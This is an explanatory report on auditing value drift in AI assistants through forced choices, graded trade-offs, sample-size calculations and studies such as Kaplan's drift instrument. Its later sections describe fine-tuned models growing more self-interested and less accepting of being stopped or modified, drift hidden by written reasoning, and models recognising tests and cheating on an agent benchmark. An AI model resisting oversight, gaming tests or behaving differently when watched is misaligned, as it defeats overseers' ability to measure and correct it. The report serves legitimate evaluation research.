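Asking many times helps only if the answers vary. An auditor can then use Thurstone's formula to estimate the size of a gap from how often each value wins, but the estimate is good only when the comparison varies by a suitable amount. The gap between the assistant's weights falls from 0.20 to 0.04. The table shows how often the assistant would pick honesty at different standard deviations, s, of the comparison.

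| Variation in the comparison (s) | Picks honesty before drift | Picks honesty after drift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 100% | 98% |
| 0.20 | 84% | 58% |
| 1.00 | 58% | 52% |

The drift is obvious only in the middle row, and even there the auditor can't be sure what caused it. If the weights had stayed at 60 and 40 but the variation had risen from 0.20 to 1.00, honesty's share of the wins would also have fallen from 84% to 58%. An update that made the assistant's answers more random could therefore look like a change in its values.

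Forced choices are better at revealing a context-specific priority, as long as the auditor asks about the right context. If the assistant had started putting comfort first only with recently bereaved users, an auditor would detect the change by asking about those users but would miss it by asking a general question about the two values.

Forced choices in a wide range of concrete dilemmas could also reveal the original drift, if the auditor compared how often each value won as well as how the values ranked. But a change of threshold could produce the same result. If the honesty side had to win by nearly 0.8 points, the assistant would tell the truth just as rarely, even with the same weights.

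To tell these explanations apart, the auditor has to vary the stakes by known amounts. This works only if the model's choices follow the stakes, and often they don't. In *Incoherent Values?* (2026), Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar improved one option in steps and kept the alternative the same. In 41% of comparisons, GPT-5.4 became less likely to pick the improving option at one or more steps, even when it reasoned in writing.

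## How do graded trade-offs locate a weight or a threshold?

Graded trade-offs measure how much weight an assistant gives one value over another, which a simple forced choice doesn't show. For example, an auditor can increase the distress that the truth would cause, step by step, until the assistant stops telling the truth. Economists use the same approach to estimate how much people would pay for things like a hotel room with a better view.

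### From choices to an exchange rate

The auditor picks two values and writes cases that put a stated amount of each at stake, keeping one amount fixed and changing the other in steps. In the business plan case, the honesty at stake could stay at 4 while the distress rises from 3.2 to 8, raising the ratio of distress to honesty from 0.8 to 2.0. The auditor presents each case many times, in separate conversations and with the options in both orders, and records how often the assistant tells the truth.

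That share usually falls gradually as the distress rises. A logistic curve describes the fall:

chance of telling the truth = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b × honesty − c × distress))).

Here b is how strongly each unit of honesty pushes the assistant towards telling the truth, and c is how strongly each unit of distress pushes it towards silence. The constant a measures any lean towards one answer, whatever the stakes. Standard software finds the values of a, b and c that make the recorded choices most likely.

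The chance is 50% when a + b × honesty − c × distress equals zero, so the indifference point is at a distress of (a + b × honesty) / c. If a is zero, this is b / c times the honesty at stake. The ratio b / c is therefore the exchange rate.

Suppose b is 1.8 and c is 1.2 before the drift. These are the assistant's weights of 0.60 and 0.40, each multiplied by 3, and their ratio is 1.5. After the drift, b is 1.56, c is 1.44 and the ratio is 1.08. The table shows how often the assistant tells the truth in each case. The last column is for an assistant that has kept its original weights but become less consistent, so its multiplier is 1 instead of 3.

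| Distress-to-honesty ratio | Before drift | After drift | Same weights, less consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 97% | 84% | 75% |
| 1.0 | 92% | 62% | 69% |
| 1.2 | 81% | 34% | 62% |
| 1.4 | 62% | 14% | 54% |
| 1.6 | 38% | 5% | 46% |
| 1.8 | 19% | 2% | 38% |
| 2.0 | 8% | 1% | 31% |

The drift moves the point where the curve crosses 50% from 1.5 to 1.08. The loss of consistency flattens the curve but leaves the crossing at 1.5. An auditor who asked only about cases with a ratio of 1.0 could easily confuse the two, because truth-telling falls sharply in both. At a ratio of 2.0, truth-telling falls with the drift but rises with the loss of consistency.

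Lower consistency also shrinks b and c by the same proportion, so the auditor should compare their ratio between audits rather than either coefficient alone.

Consistency can change for reasons unrelated to values. A language model gives every possible next word a score and then picks one at random, favouring high scores. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) show that this procedure is mathematically the same as the economists' logistic model of choice, with the scores as the utilities. Doubling the temperature halves both coefficients, so their ratio stays the same. At a temperature of zero, the model gives the same answer to the same question every time, and the curve becomes a single step. With an open model, an auditor can read the scores directly instead of repeating each question.

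A model may also sometimes answer without regard to the stakes. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) give such lapses their own parameter in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*. Without that parameter, a few lapses in easy cases could make the whole curve look flatter than it is.

### Telling a weight from a threshold

A single series can't always show whether a weight or a threshold has moved. Suppose the assistant keeps its original weights but now speaks only when the honesty side scores at least 0.67 points higher. With honesty at 4, it switches at a distress of 4.33, the same point as after the drift. The auditor can tell the two explanations apart by repeating the series with different amounts of honesty at stake.

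| Honesty at stake | Original indifference point | After the weights drift | After only the threshold moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.00 | 2.17 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 6.00 | 4.33 | 4.33 |
| 6 | 9.00 | 6.50 | 7.33 |

If the weights have drifted, each extra unit of honesty offsets only 1.08 units of distress. If only the threshold has moved, each extra unit still offsets 1.5, but every indifference point is 1.67 lower. In the formula, the weights affect b and c, and the threshold affects a. If the indifference points don't lie on a straight line, the exchange rate varies with the amounts of honesty and distress.

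The constant a can also reflect a preference for whichever option comes first, so an auditor who always listed "tell the truth" first could mistake a change in that preference for a change in the threshold.

### A different rate for some users

To test for a context-specific priority, the auditor runs the series with and without the context and lets the coefficients differ:

a + (b + b′ × G) × honesty − (c + c′ × G) × distress,

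where G is 1 if the user is recently bereaved and 0 otherwise. Statisticians call b′ and c′ interaction terms. If the assistant's weights for bereaved users are 0.45 and 0.55, b′ is −0.45 and c′ is 0.45. The coefficients for these users are then 1.35 and 1.65, which gives an exchange rate of 0.82. With honesty at 4, the assistant goes silent at a distress of 3.27 instead of 6.

Interaction terms can differ from zero even when the exchange rate is the same. If the assistant were merely less consistent with bereaved users, its coefficients for them might be 1.2 and 0.8, both lower than usual but still in a ratio of 1.5.

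As with forced choices, this works only for contexts that the auditor has thought to include.

### Choosing the next question

Questions about cases far from the indifference point reveal little, because the assistant answers nearly all of them the same way. Adaptive questioning uses the answers so far to choose the next case. The simplest version halves the range each time. Starting from ratios of 0.8 to 2.0, the auditor asks about 1.4, and the assistant tells the truth. It stays silent at 1.7 and 1.55, then tells the truth at 1.475. These four answers narrow the range to 1.475 to 1.55.

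This works only if the assistant is perfectly consistent. In the table, it stays silent 38% of the time at a ratio of 1.4, and one such answer would permanently send the search into the wrong half. It is safer to refit the curve after each batch of answers and then ask more questions near the estimated crossing.

*Utility Engineering* does something similar with hundreds of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to a fall in global poverty. It first fits a utility to each outcome using choices between randomly selected pairs. It then adds pairs of outcomes that have close estimated utilities and have appeared in few comparisons, and fits the utilities again. This gave more accurate results than using only random pairs for the same number of questions.

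Questions near the crossing locate it efficiently but provide little information about how steep the curve is, so an auditor who also wants to measure consistency needs some easier cases.

### What a hotel view is worth

In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) used choices between hotel rooms to estimate exchange rates between room attributes and money. They told each model that a user relied on it for every decision, then had it choose one room from each of 240 pairs. The rooms varied in price, from 1,600 to 3,200 Hong Kong dollars a night, and in six other attributes, such as the view and access to the hotel's club.

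Dividing an attribute's coefficient by the price coefficient gives the model's willingness to pay for that attribute. For GPT-4o, club access raised the log-odds of choosing a room by about 7.44, and each extra HK$1,000 lowered them by about 5.52, so club access was worth about HK$1,350 a night (7.44 / 5.52 × 1,000).

The researchers then swapped the order of the rooms in every pair and repeated the experiment. The table gives the estimates in Hong Kong dollars before and after the swap, along with estimates from an earlier study of human guests.

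| | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Human guests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Club access | 1,874, then 1,529 | 1,349, then 1,473 | 849, then 725 | 437 |
| Free cancellation | 1,616, then 1,234 | 712, then 747 | 439, then 403 | 122 |
| Harbour view | 511, then 193 | 116, then 365 | 264, then 241 | 771 |

Seven of the nine estimates changed by 5% to 24%. The assistant's drift from 1.5 to 1.08 is a 28% fall, so it would be fairly clear in Gemini but not in Llama. GPT-4o's value for the view tripled, but in the original order the view's effect on its choices was too small to distinguish from zero. Exchange rates seem easiest to measure for things that strongly affect the choice.

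Putting the prices in US dollars generally made little difference. Wording mattered much more. Leaving breakfast and evening cocktails out of the club's description roughly halved the value of access for all three models. Adding a sentence about beautiful sunsets and famous people's boats nearly doubled the value of the view for Gemini and more than quadrupled it for the other two.

Reusens and colleagues warn that hotels could exploit this sensitivity. The worry is reasonable, but some of the effect may be sensible, since a club that serves breakfast is worth more than one that might not. The same problem would arise with distress, because "the user will cry all evening" describes more of it than "the user will be upset."

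Sometimes the choices yielded no usable exchange rate. When the researchers described the user as a student on a tight budget, Gemini picked the cheaper room every time, so its choices didn't show how much it would pay for anything else. When they described a business traveller whose company was paying, Gemini's estimated value for club access rose to HK$92,562 a night, probably because the calculation divides by the weight on price, which was close to zero. After the researchers added examples of the traveller choosing expensive rooms, Gemini's choices seemed to favour higher prices, which made the ratio meaningless.

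An honesty audit could have the same problem. If the assistant told the truth at every ratio up to 2.0, the auditor could conclude only that its exchange rate, if it had one, was above 2.0. The auditor could not detect a drift from 4 to 3 without testing higher ratios.

### Exchange rates between lives

*Utility Engineering* used a graded trade-off to measure patience. Models chose between $1,000 now and a different amount after a delay of up to 60 months. A logistic curve fitted to the choices gave the delayed amount that was worth as much to the model as $1,000 now.

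Its best-known exchange rates, between human lives, came from a less direct method. Models chose between outcomes such as saving different numbers of people from different countries. The researchers fitted a utility to each outcome, then fitted a curve to the utilities for each group:

utility = a × ln(number of people) + b.

Two outcomes with the same utility on these curves give an exchange rate. For GPT-4o, the rate appeared to be about 10 American lives for one Japanese life, and about 10 Christian lives for one atheist life.

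The question doesn't quite support such a dramatic reading, because it didn't say that choosing one group meant letting the other die. It asked which of two "observations about the state of the world" the model would prefer, so a model could treat it as a choice between two pieces of good news.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that the preferences between countries also depended on the answer options. When they gave GPT-4o a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, it chose "no preference" in every comparison. On a four-point scale without one, it favoured some countries over others. Khan and colleagues conclude that the answers come largely from the question format and don't reveal stable preferences.

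That conclusion may be too strong. A model could produce both results if it had a slight preference, or if it had learned that "no preference" is the approved answer about human lives. But if the preference is slight, "10 lives for one" greatly exaggerates it.

The logarithm makes this kind of exaggeration easy. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) lists utilities for GPT-5.4 mini that run from −2.17 for saving one Christian to 2.49 for saving a thousand. On a logarithmic curve through those two points, a gap of only 0.47 between two groups would make one life in the higher group worth two in the other, and a gap of 1.55 would make it worth ten. *Utility Engineering* found that GPT-4o's utilities correlated strongly across seven languages and various phrasings, but two sets of utilities can correlate closely and still imply different exchange rates.

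Buchanan and Foster found a similar pattern when twelve models chose between investments with different returns and risks. The order of a model's preferences was fairly stable, but their strength wasn't. Moving an option to another position could change its value to the model, and so could adding a third option that was clearly worse. These effects changed the model's choice only when it was close to indifferent.

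This complicates graded trade-offs, which depend on choices near indifference, and is another reason to keep the questions identical across audits.

A logistic fit can also hide irregular choices. Ajayi and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 sometimes became less likely to choose an option as the option improved, which a smooth curve would average out. Auditors should therefore look at the raw choices and check how well the curve predicts new ones. *Utility Engineering* left out groups whose utilities didn't fit a logarithmic curve. This is sensible when estimating rates, but it makes the model's values look more regular than they are.

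### Measuring honesty and kindness without natural units

Honesty and comfort don't come in countable units the way money and lives do. An auditor can't write "distress: 6 out of 10" in a prompt and expect the assistant to treat it as one and a half times as bad as a 4.

*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using units from a model of polite speech that psychologists developed for people. Someone has baked a cake and asks what the speaker thought of it. The language model is given the speaker's true opinion, from one to five stars, and picks one of eight remarks, such as "not amazing".

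The researchers explain these picks with three weights. The first is on informing the listener, measured by how likely the listener is to work out the true rating from the remark. The second is on kindness, measured by how many stars the listener will think the cake got. The third is on the impression the speaker gives of their own priorities, such as seeming kind. A separate parameter measures how closely the choices follow these weights, so the researchers can distinguish a change in consistency from a change in priorities.

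They also ask the language model a yes-or-no question about whether the speaker thought the cake fitted each description. This precaution is valuable because an update could change what "not amazing" means to a model, and so change its choice of remarks without changing how it weighs its values. An honesty auditor could likewise ask the assistant separately how distressing each case would be. If its estimates of distress had risen since the last audit, that might explain why it told the truth less often.

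Murthy and colleagues tracked the weights through eight training runs, one for each combination of two open models, two feedback datasets and two preference optimisation methods. The weights shifted most in the first quarter of training, so an auditor who first measured them halfway through would miss much of the change.

The feedback data affected the weights as expected. Models trained on UltraFeedback, which emphasises truthfulness and following instructions, put more weight on informing the listener. Models trained on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, which emphasises harmlessness and helpfulness, put more weight on kindness. But the starting model seemed to matter more than the data or the training method.

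These results are compatible with Bhatia and colleagues' finding that changes in stance during preference optimisation were mostly small, since an early shift can still be small.

Instructions also changed the weights. In *Using Cognitive Models to Reveal Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy and Qian (2025) told commercial models to make someone feel good rather than give informative feedback. The models then put less weight on informing, and they reacted more strongly to such instructions than people did. Murthy and Qian conclude that simple prompts can change these values drastically. An auditor who compared two versions of an assistant under different instructions might therefore measure the effect of the instructions rather than the drift.

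The weights are only as reliable as the model of speech used to estimate them. On choices the researchers had not used for fitting, the fitted values had an average squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for randomly chosen values. This is a clear improvement, but motives that the model doesn't include could account for some of the remaining error.

An auditor can detect drift with a scale that stays the same between tests, even if its units have no clear meaning. If the auditor reuses the same twenty descriptions of upset users, in the same order of severity, a shift in the switching point is evidence of change. The size of the shift is harder to interpret, because a move from the eighth description to the sixth doesn't obviously translate into an exchange rate between values.

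### From choice tests to games

Abels and colleagues tested whether weights from graded choices predict behaviour in a richer setting. They gave three open models ten established choice tests and five new ones. Some were price lists, in which each row offers the same two things at a different price, and the row where the model switches from one to the other marks its indifference point. Together, the tests measured the weight the models gave to their own earnings, other people's earnings, inequality and the environment.

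Environmental outcomes in the games had no natural unit, so the researchers scaled them against earnings. In a typical case, the gap between the best and worst possible environmental outcomes equalled the average gap between the best and worst possible earnings. This makes the amounts comparable, but it also makes the weight depend on the range of possible outcomes.

The same models then played three games with a scripted partner. In the first, each token a player gave to a common fund returned less than a token's value to the giver but increased the players' combined earnings. In the second, the players risked a loss if together they contributed too little. In the third, they shared a resource that they could use up. The researchers told the models in advance how the partner would behave.

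The weights from the tests didn't carry over to the games. In the tests, all three models gave a partner's earnings about as much weight as their own. In the games, they gave the partner's earnings almost no weight, and they also gave less weight to the environment. Poor planning can't fully explain this, because even in the final round, when there was nothing left to plan for, the models earned more for themselves than the tests predicted.

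When the researchers gave the models personas with different priorities, weights estimated in one game were generally a much better guide to the weights in other games than the test results were, especially for money and the environment. Each game had only one description, so other wordings might have changed the results. Even so, an auditor should probably set graded trade-offs in realistic conversations instead of abstract menus.

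*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* found another gap between measured preferences and behaviour. Researchers compared 8,400 pairs of work samples. In each pair, one sample was linked to an outcome with a high fitted utility and the other to an outcome with a low one. Although the utilities differed substantially, the models' preferences had no clear overall effect on quality in blind comparisons.

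The personas also provided a rough test of how finely the method can measure a weight. The estimates correlated well with the weights Abels and colleagues intended for each persona, at 0.83 in the choice tests and between 0.87 and 0.92 in the games. But for personas with intended weights of 33% and 50% on money, the estimates averaged 47% and 48% in the games, and 29% and 35% in the choice tests. The 17-point difference shrank to about one point in the games and about five in the tests, and the assistant's drift is only eight points.

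These averages combine personas that differ in other ways and were instructed in words, not numbers. The models may never have adopted the intended weights, in which case the estimates could be right. Fine-tuning gives an auditor more control. Buchanan and Foster trained an open model towards several preset levels of risk tolerance, and its choices closely matched the targets. An auditor could therefore use copies of an assistant trained to known exchange rates to test both graded choices and self-reports.

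## How small a shift can be detected, and how many questions does it take?

If an assistant tells the truth in seven of ten conversations before an update and in five of ten after it, its priorities may have drifted, or the difference may be luck. Luck becomes a less plausible explanation if the difference persists over more answers. The number of answers an auditor needs depends mostly on which questions the auditor asks.

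### Asking near the indifference point

Suppose the assistant's chance of telling the truth follows a logistic curve with a slope of 5 on the logarithm of the distress-to-honesty ratio. The chance is then

1 / (1 + (ratio / indifference point)⁵),

where the indifference point is a ratio of 1.5 before the drift and 1.08 after it. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give a formula for the number of independent answers needed from each version to detect a change from one proportion, p₁, to another, p₂:

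n = (a + b)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Setting a to 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and setting b to 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change (80% power). With these values, (a + b)² is 7.85.

At a ratio of 1.27, which lies between the two indifference points, the drift lowers the assistant's chance of telling the truth from 69.7% to 31.1%. The formula gives 7.85 × (0.211 + 0.214) / 0.386² = 22.4, so the auditor needs 23 answers from each version. At a ratio of 5, both versions of the assistant almost always stay silent. The drift removes only about two honest answers in a thousand, so detecting it takes about 6,000 answers from each version.

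| Distress-to-honesty ratio | Tells the truth before drift | Tells the truth after drift | Answers needed from each version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.6% | 97.9% | 705 |
| 1.0 | 88% | 60% | 34 |
| 1.27 | 70% | 31% | 23 |
| 1.5 | 50% | 16% | 27 |
| 2.0 | 19% | 4% | 72 |
| 3.0 | 3.0% | 0.6% | 476 |
| 5.0 | 0.24% | 0.05% | about 6,000 |

An auditor can't know in advance where the indifference point will move, but can detect the drift with only 27 answers by asking at the old point. This works equally well for drift in either direction.

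Tests for rare bad behaviour have the same problem as the question at a ratio of 5. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model.

The figure of 23 answers is a rough minimum. A slightly different formula in *Statistical primer* gives 26, and both formulas rely on an approximation that works less well for small samples. The slope affects the result more than the choice of formula does. If the slope were 2.5 instead of 5, the auditor would need 94 answers.

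Real models may not follow a smooth curve. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, asked 44 open models whether using a tool was wise in situations such as a very dry room, and scored how much each action would help. The models mostly responded to whether an action made things worse, and no model was reliably more likely to approve a very helpful action than a slightly helpful one. If an assistant's choices also changed abruptly at a certain level of distress, a few answers would be enough to detect the drift, but only on questions between the old and new switching points.

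### Smaller shifts

Halving the drift roughly quadruples the number of answers needed to detect it. If the question is placed midway between the old and new indifference points, detecting a fall in honesty's share of the weight from 60% to 56% takes 92 answers from each version. A fall to 58% takes 366, and a fall to 59% takes about 1,460. An auditor who collected enough answers could therefore detect a very small shift, as long as nothing else about the test changed between versions.

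Measuring a shift takes more answers than detecting one. Naqvi and colleagues warn that a study designed only to detect an effect usually can't estimate its size precisely. The assistant's exchange rate falls by 28%, from 1.5 to 1.08. With 23 typical answers from each version, the 95% confidence interval for that fall would run from about 7% to 44%, even if the auditor already knew the slope. With 368 answers from each version, it would run from about 23% to 32%.

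### One context in ten

Suppose the auditor asks about ten kinds of user, always at a ratio of 1.27, and the weights have drifted for only one of them, the recently bereaved. If the auditor pools the answers, the share of honest ones falls from 69.7% to 65.8%, and detecting the drift takes about 2,300 answers from each version.

Testing each context separately avoids this dilution but creates more chances for a false alarm. With ten tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. The simplest correction divides the 5% by ten, which raises *a* in the formula from 1.96 to 2.81. The auditor then needs 39 answers per context, or 390 from each version, about a sixth as many as with pooling. The result also shows which context has changed.

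*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes software that offers Holm's method, a less strict correction that applies the full penalty only to the clearest result and relaxes it for the others. It has no advantage when only one context has changed. Chandrahas used it to compare nine models' scores on an exam with 14,042 questions. After correcting for all 36 comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking could have been due to chance. Those three gaps were between 0.8 and 1.3 percentage points.

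Pooling works better when the drift is widespread. If the assistant's weights had changed for all ten kinds of user, 23 pooled answers from each version would be enough to detect it. An auditor who doesn't know whether the drift is widespread can analyse the same answers separately for each kind of user and pooled together, counting the pooled comparison as an eleventh test.

### Answers that aren't independent

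If all 39 answers about bereaved users came from one question about one widow, the auditor would learn only that the assistant now answers that question differently. The assistant might treat other bereaved users as before.

Answers to similar questions also tend to agree with each other, so each one adds less information. Naqvi and colleagues adjust for this by multiplying the number of answers by the design effect:

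1 + (m − 1) × r,

where m is the number of answers in each group and r is the correlation within groups. With six wordings of each question and a correlation of 0.2, the auditor needs twice as many answers.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, analysed a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for questions that shared a passage made the standard error three times as large.

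Repeating questions helps only up to a point. In one of Miller's examples, which has 198 questions, asking each question ten times instead of once reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. By the same formula, even endless repetition would reduce it only to 6.6 points. To detect a smaller difference, the auditor needs new questions.

New questions help less when they come from only a few sources. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes that standard corrections still understate the error when there are few groups, and that a single source gives no information about how much sources differ. *GYROval* cites about 50 groups as a common minimum.

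Giving both versions the same questions can greatly reduce the number needed. In the original example, where the assistant follows its rule exactly, the drift lowers its rate of telling the truth from 67% to 54% over the full range of cases. Comparing the versions on separate random samples would take 225 cases each. If both versions answered the same cases, 54 would be enough by Miller's formula, because most cases get the same answer from both versions and the differences all go in one direction. Without the old version, the auditor can still make this comparison if someone has kept its answers.

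### Changes of wording

Asking each question in several wordings helps show that a result doesn't depend on one phrase, as long as both versions get the same wordings. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026), five leading models reached the same verdict on both wordings of a moral scenario in at least nine of ten pairs. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), rewording the instructions shifted Llama 3.3 70B's preferences between countries far less than changing the setting did, for example from a news article to a Reddit post.

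These results are less reassuring for questions near an indifference point, where small differences can decide the answer. Answers to yes-or-no questions can also reflect a bias toward one answer. Dong and colleagues found that three Qwen3.5 models looked reluctant to act mostly because they were biased toward answering "no". When the researchers reversed some questions so that "no" meant acting, much of the apparent reluctance disappeared. An update that changed this bias could look like a change in the model's threshold for acting, so an auditor should word each question both ways.

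### Kaplan's test of drift

Kaplan's instrument for detecting drift, published in October 2026, uses many of these precautions. It builds on *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026), which tested whether more efficient ways of running a model made its answers worse. The October study tested Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason in writing before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which does not.

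Kaplan wrote 30 questions about self-interest, such as whether the model would decline resources its task didn't need, and 30 about whether it would accept being stopped or modified. Each question had six paraphrases. Kaplan also used 35 harmful requests from a standard test. Another model classified each reply as aligned or not, and Kaplan measured drift as the change in the share of aligned replies.

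The first step was to compare each model with itself. Every version answered every question twice, so the true difference between the two sets of answers was zero, whatever mistakes the classifier made. The measured difference on self-interest was still typically about 3 percentage points. Its 95% confidence interval excluded zero for 2 of the 40 combinations of model and settings, the number expected by chance. Without this comparison, an auditor could easily mistake a 3-point difference for drift.

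To create drift of known strength, Kaplan fine-tuned copies of the models on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers from 0% to 100%. Kaplan mainly compared these copies with the one trained only on correct answers, because fine-tuning can have side effects whatever its content. For example, Llama's refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 19 percentage points after training on correct answers alone.

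Kaplan also found that, in the self-interest comparisons, the classifier accounted for 2% to 16% of the noise and the models' own randomness for 73% to 96%. Asking more questions would therefore have helped much more than improving the classifier.

At 80% power, the smallest detectable drift on self-interest was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, 6.5 to 8 points for Qwen with reasoning off, and 8 to 11 points for Llama. For harmful requests, which had fewer questions and no paraphrases, it was between 11 and 23 points. Kaplan estimates that detecting 5 points of self-interest drift in the noisier models would take 50 to 140 questions. The confidence intervals may be slightly too narrow because 30 questions is below the usual minimum number of groups, but the comparisons of each model with itself showed no sign of this.

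A smaller detectable change doesn't always mean a more sensitive test. With reasoning on, Qwen gave aligned answers about 95% of the time, so its answers varied little, but the same training also changed them less. In the honesty example, a question at a ratio of 0.5 would produce very steady answers but detect the drift poorly.

Kaplan's findings of no drift differ in how much drift they could have missed. For Qwen with reasoning on, training on 75% harmful answers produced a change of −1.2 points, with a 90% interval from −2.9 to +0.9, so a drift of more than about 3 points was unlikely. With reasoning off, training on 25% harmful answers produced a change of −4.7 points. This was also not clearly different from zero, but the interval ran from −9.2 to +0.3, so calling it "no drift" would hide what could easily be a substantial one.

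Even the first bound is a little optimistic because it leaves out differences between the servers that ran the models. Those differences moved readings of the unmodified model by up to about 3 points, and asking more questions wouldn't remove this error.

An overall score can mislead because averaging dilutes changes that occur in only some dimensions, or in only one context in ten. In an earlier trial, Kaplan asked 47 questions covering seven dimensions, including sycophancy and truthfulness. After fully harmful training, the overall share of aligned answers fell by only 2.6 points, which was within the noise. But self-interest worsened by about 18 points and acceptance of oversight by about 16, although the oversight result was borderline.

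Kaplan chose those two dimensions for the main study because they had moved most, and selecting them this way tends to exaggerate an effect. With new questions, self-interest changed by 12 points. An auditor who searches many values for the largest change should likewise confirm it with new questions.

### Drift that reasoning conceals

Kaplan's most surprising result came from turning off Qwen's written reasoning. The table shows the percentage-point change in aligned answers about self-interest, relative to copies trained only on correct advice.

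| Harmful share of training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

At the 75% dose, Qwen changed by 30 points with reasoning off, but an auditor who tested it only with reasoning on would have found no change. Qwen's internal activity had also shifted at that dose. A reading associated with power-seeking had moved 71% of the way to its level after fully harmful training.

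A little reasoning hid most of the drift. In another run at the 75% dose, drift fell from 21 points to 5 when the model could write 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) before answering. Replacing the reasoning with repeated dots or a repeated sentence also seemed to hide some of the drift, but this result was less certain.

Qwen's reasoning was aligned about as often as its answers, so it didn't seem to be reasoning its way to selfish conclusions and then covering them up. Kaplan suggests that the fine-tuning, which contained no written reasoning, mainly changed how the model answered directly. Reasoning might also give the model's original safety training more influence. Training on the same answers with reasoning included would help test the first explanation.

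Calling the drift "hidden" is fair only if someone might turn the reasoning off. If an assistant always reasons, the test with reasoning on better predicts its behavior. But businesses often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, and the drift could then appear without further training.

Reasoning doesn't affect every disposition this way. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) measured "warm restraint" in 11 models with reasoning on and off. Reasoning significantly increased it in three models and didn't significantly reduce it in any. The study didn't measure how much drift each setting revealed.

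Reasoning may affect what models say about their values more than it affects their choices. In Madur's study, turning reasoning on changed 1% to 9% of moral verdicts, depending on the model, but changed the ethical framework the model said it was using in 9% to 19% of scenarios. Some of that difference is probably noise, because models chose among six frameworks but only two verdicts, and their choice of framework also varied more when nothing had changed. Letting a model reason can make its self-report more accurate, as Atkinson and colleagues found, but auditors should also question it with reasoning turned off.

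### Models that recognise a test

A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test can mislead an auditor, however many questions the auditor asks. In *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), 12 models distinguished records of tests from records of real use with scores between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Newer commercial models did better than older ones from the same developer. The study did not measure whether recognising a test changed the models' behaviour.

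Knowing that it is being tested may affect a model less than guessing the test's purpose. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied how six models responded to warnings and restrictions during long tasks. Telling the models that they were in a test had no significant effect. Telling them what the test was for improved their results substantially, and giving them a false purpose made the results worse. All six also did worse in tests than in comparable real use, so tests don't always make models look safer than they are.

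For an honesty audit, this is a reason to ask about a business plan without mentioning that the question is about honesty.

If recognising a test affected both versions equally, the effect might cancel out in a comparison, but an update can change the effect. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Anthropic's models with and without a line stating that they were in a benchmark of agent behaviour. Adding the line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The gap between the two models was therefore 23 points without the line and 46 points with it. The result is tentative and comes from one test environment, but it shows how an update could make the same test exaggerate or understate a change in behaviour.

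In 43% of its automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found signs that recognising a test had influenced the model's choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company says little about how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that information, it is hard to know how much to discount the audit results.

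Two other models rated Kaplan's questions as very test-like, about 6 out of 7 on average. But the self-interest questions that looked most like tests showed no more or less drift than the others. This is some reassurance about accidental drift, though it can't rule out a model that deliberately conceals drift. Using real conversations would make a test harder to recognise. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes monitoring models during training and use as well as giving them fixed tests.

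### Does this rule out asking the model?

Kaplan argues against asking a model about itself because the changed parameters also produce its answer, and this argument has some merit. Fine-tuning the tested model doesn't change the classifier or its constant errors, but it can change how the model describes itself. So even if the model gives the same answer before and after an update, its priorities may have changed.

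However, a change in self-report may still be informative. Kaplan's own questions are often about what the model would do, because a chatbot can't take over a server or resist being shut down. The answers are close to self-reports, and they revealed the drift in self-interest. Kaplan only had to check whether the answers changed under controlled conditions, not whether they were true. An auditor can check stated weights for changes in the same way.

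Kaplan accepts internal readings more readily than self-report, although both come from the changed model. Training Qwen on only correct medical advice made its behaviour no less aligned, but moved its power-seeking reading a long way. Harmful advice added only about half that amount. Kaplan still recommends using the readings, provided the auditor compares them with those of a model trained on harmless data. Self-report should be allowed on the same terms, with the same checks on unchanged models and on copies with known drift or harmless fine-tuning.

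Kaplan's argument therefore rules out relying on self-report alone, especially when it shows no change, but still allows using it alongside tests of behaviour. Those tests can also miss drift, as they did when Qwen's reasoning was on.

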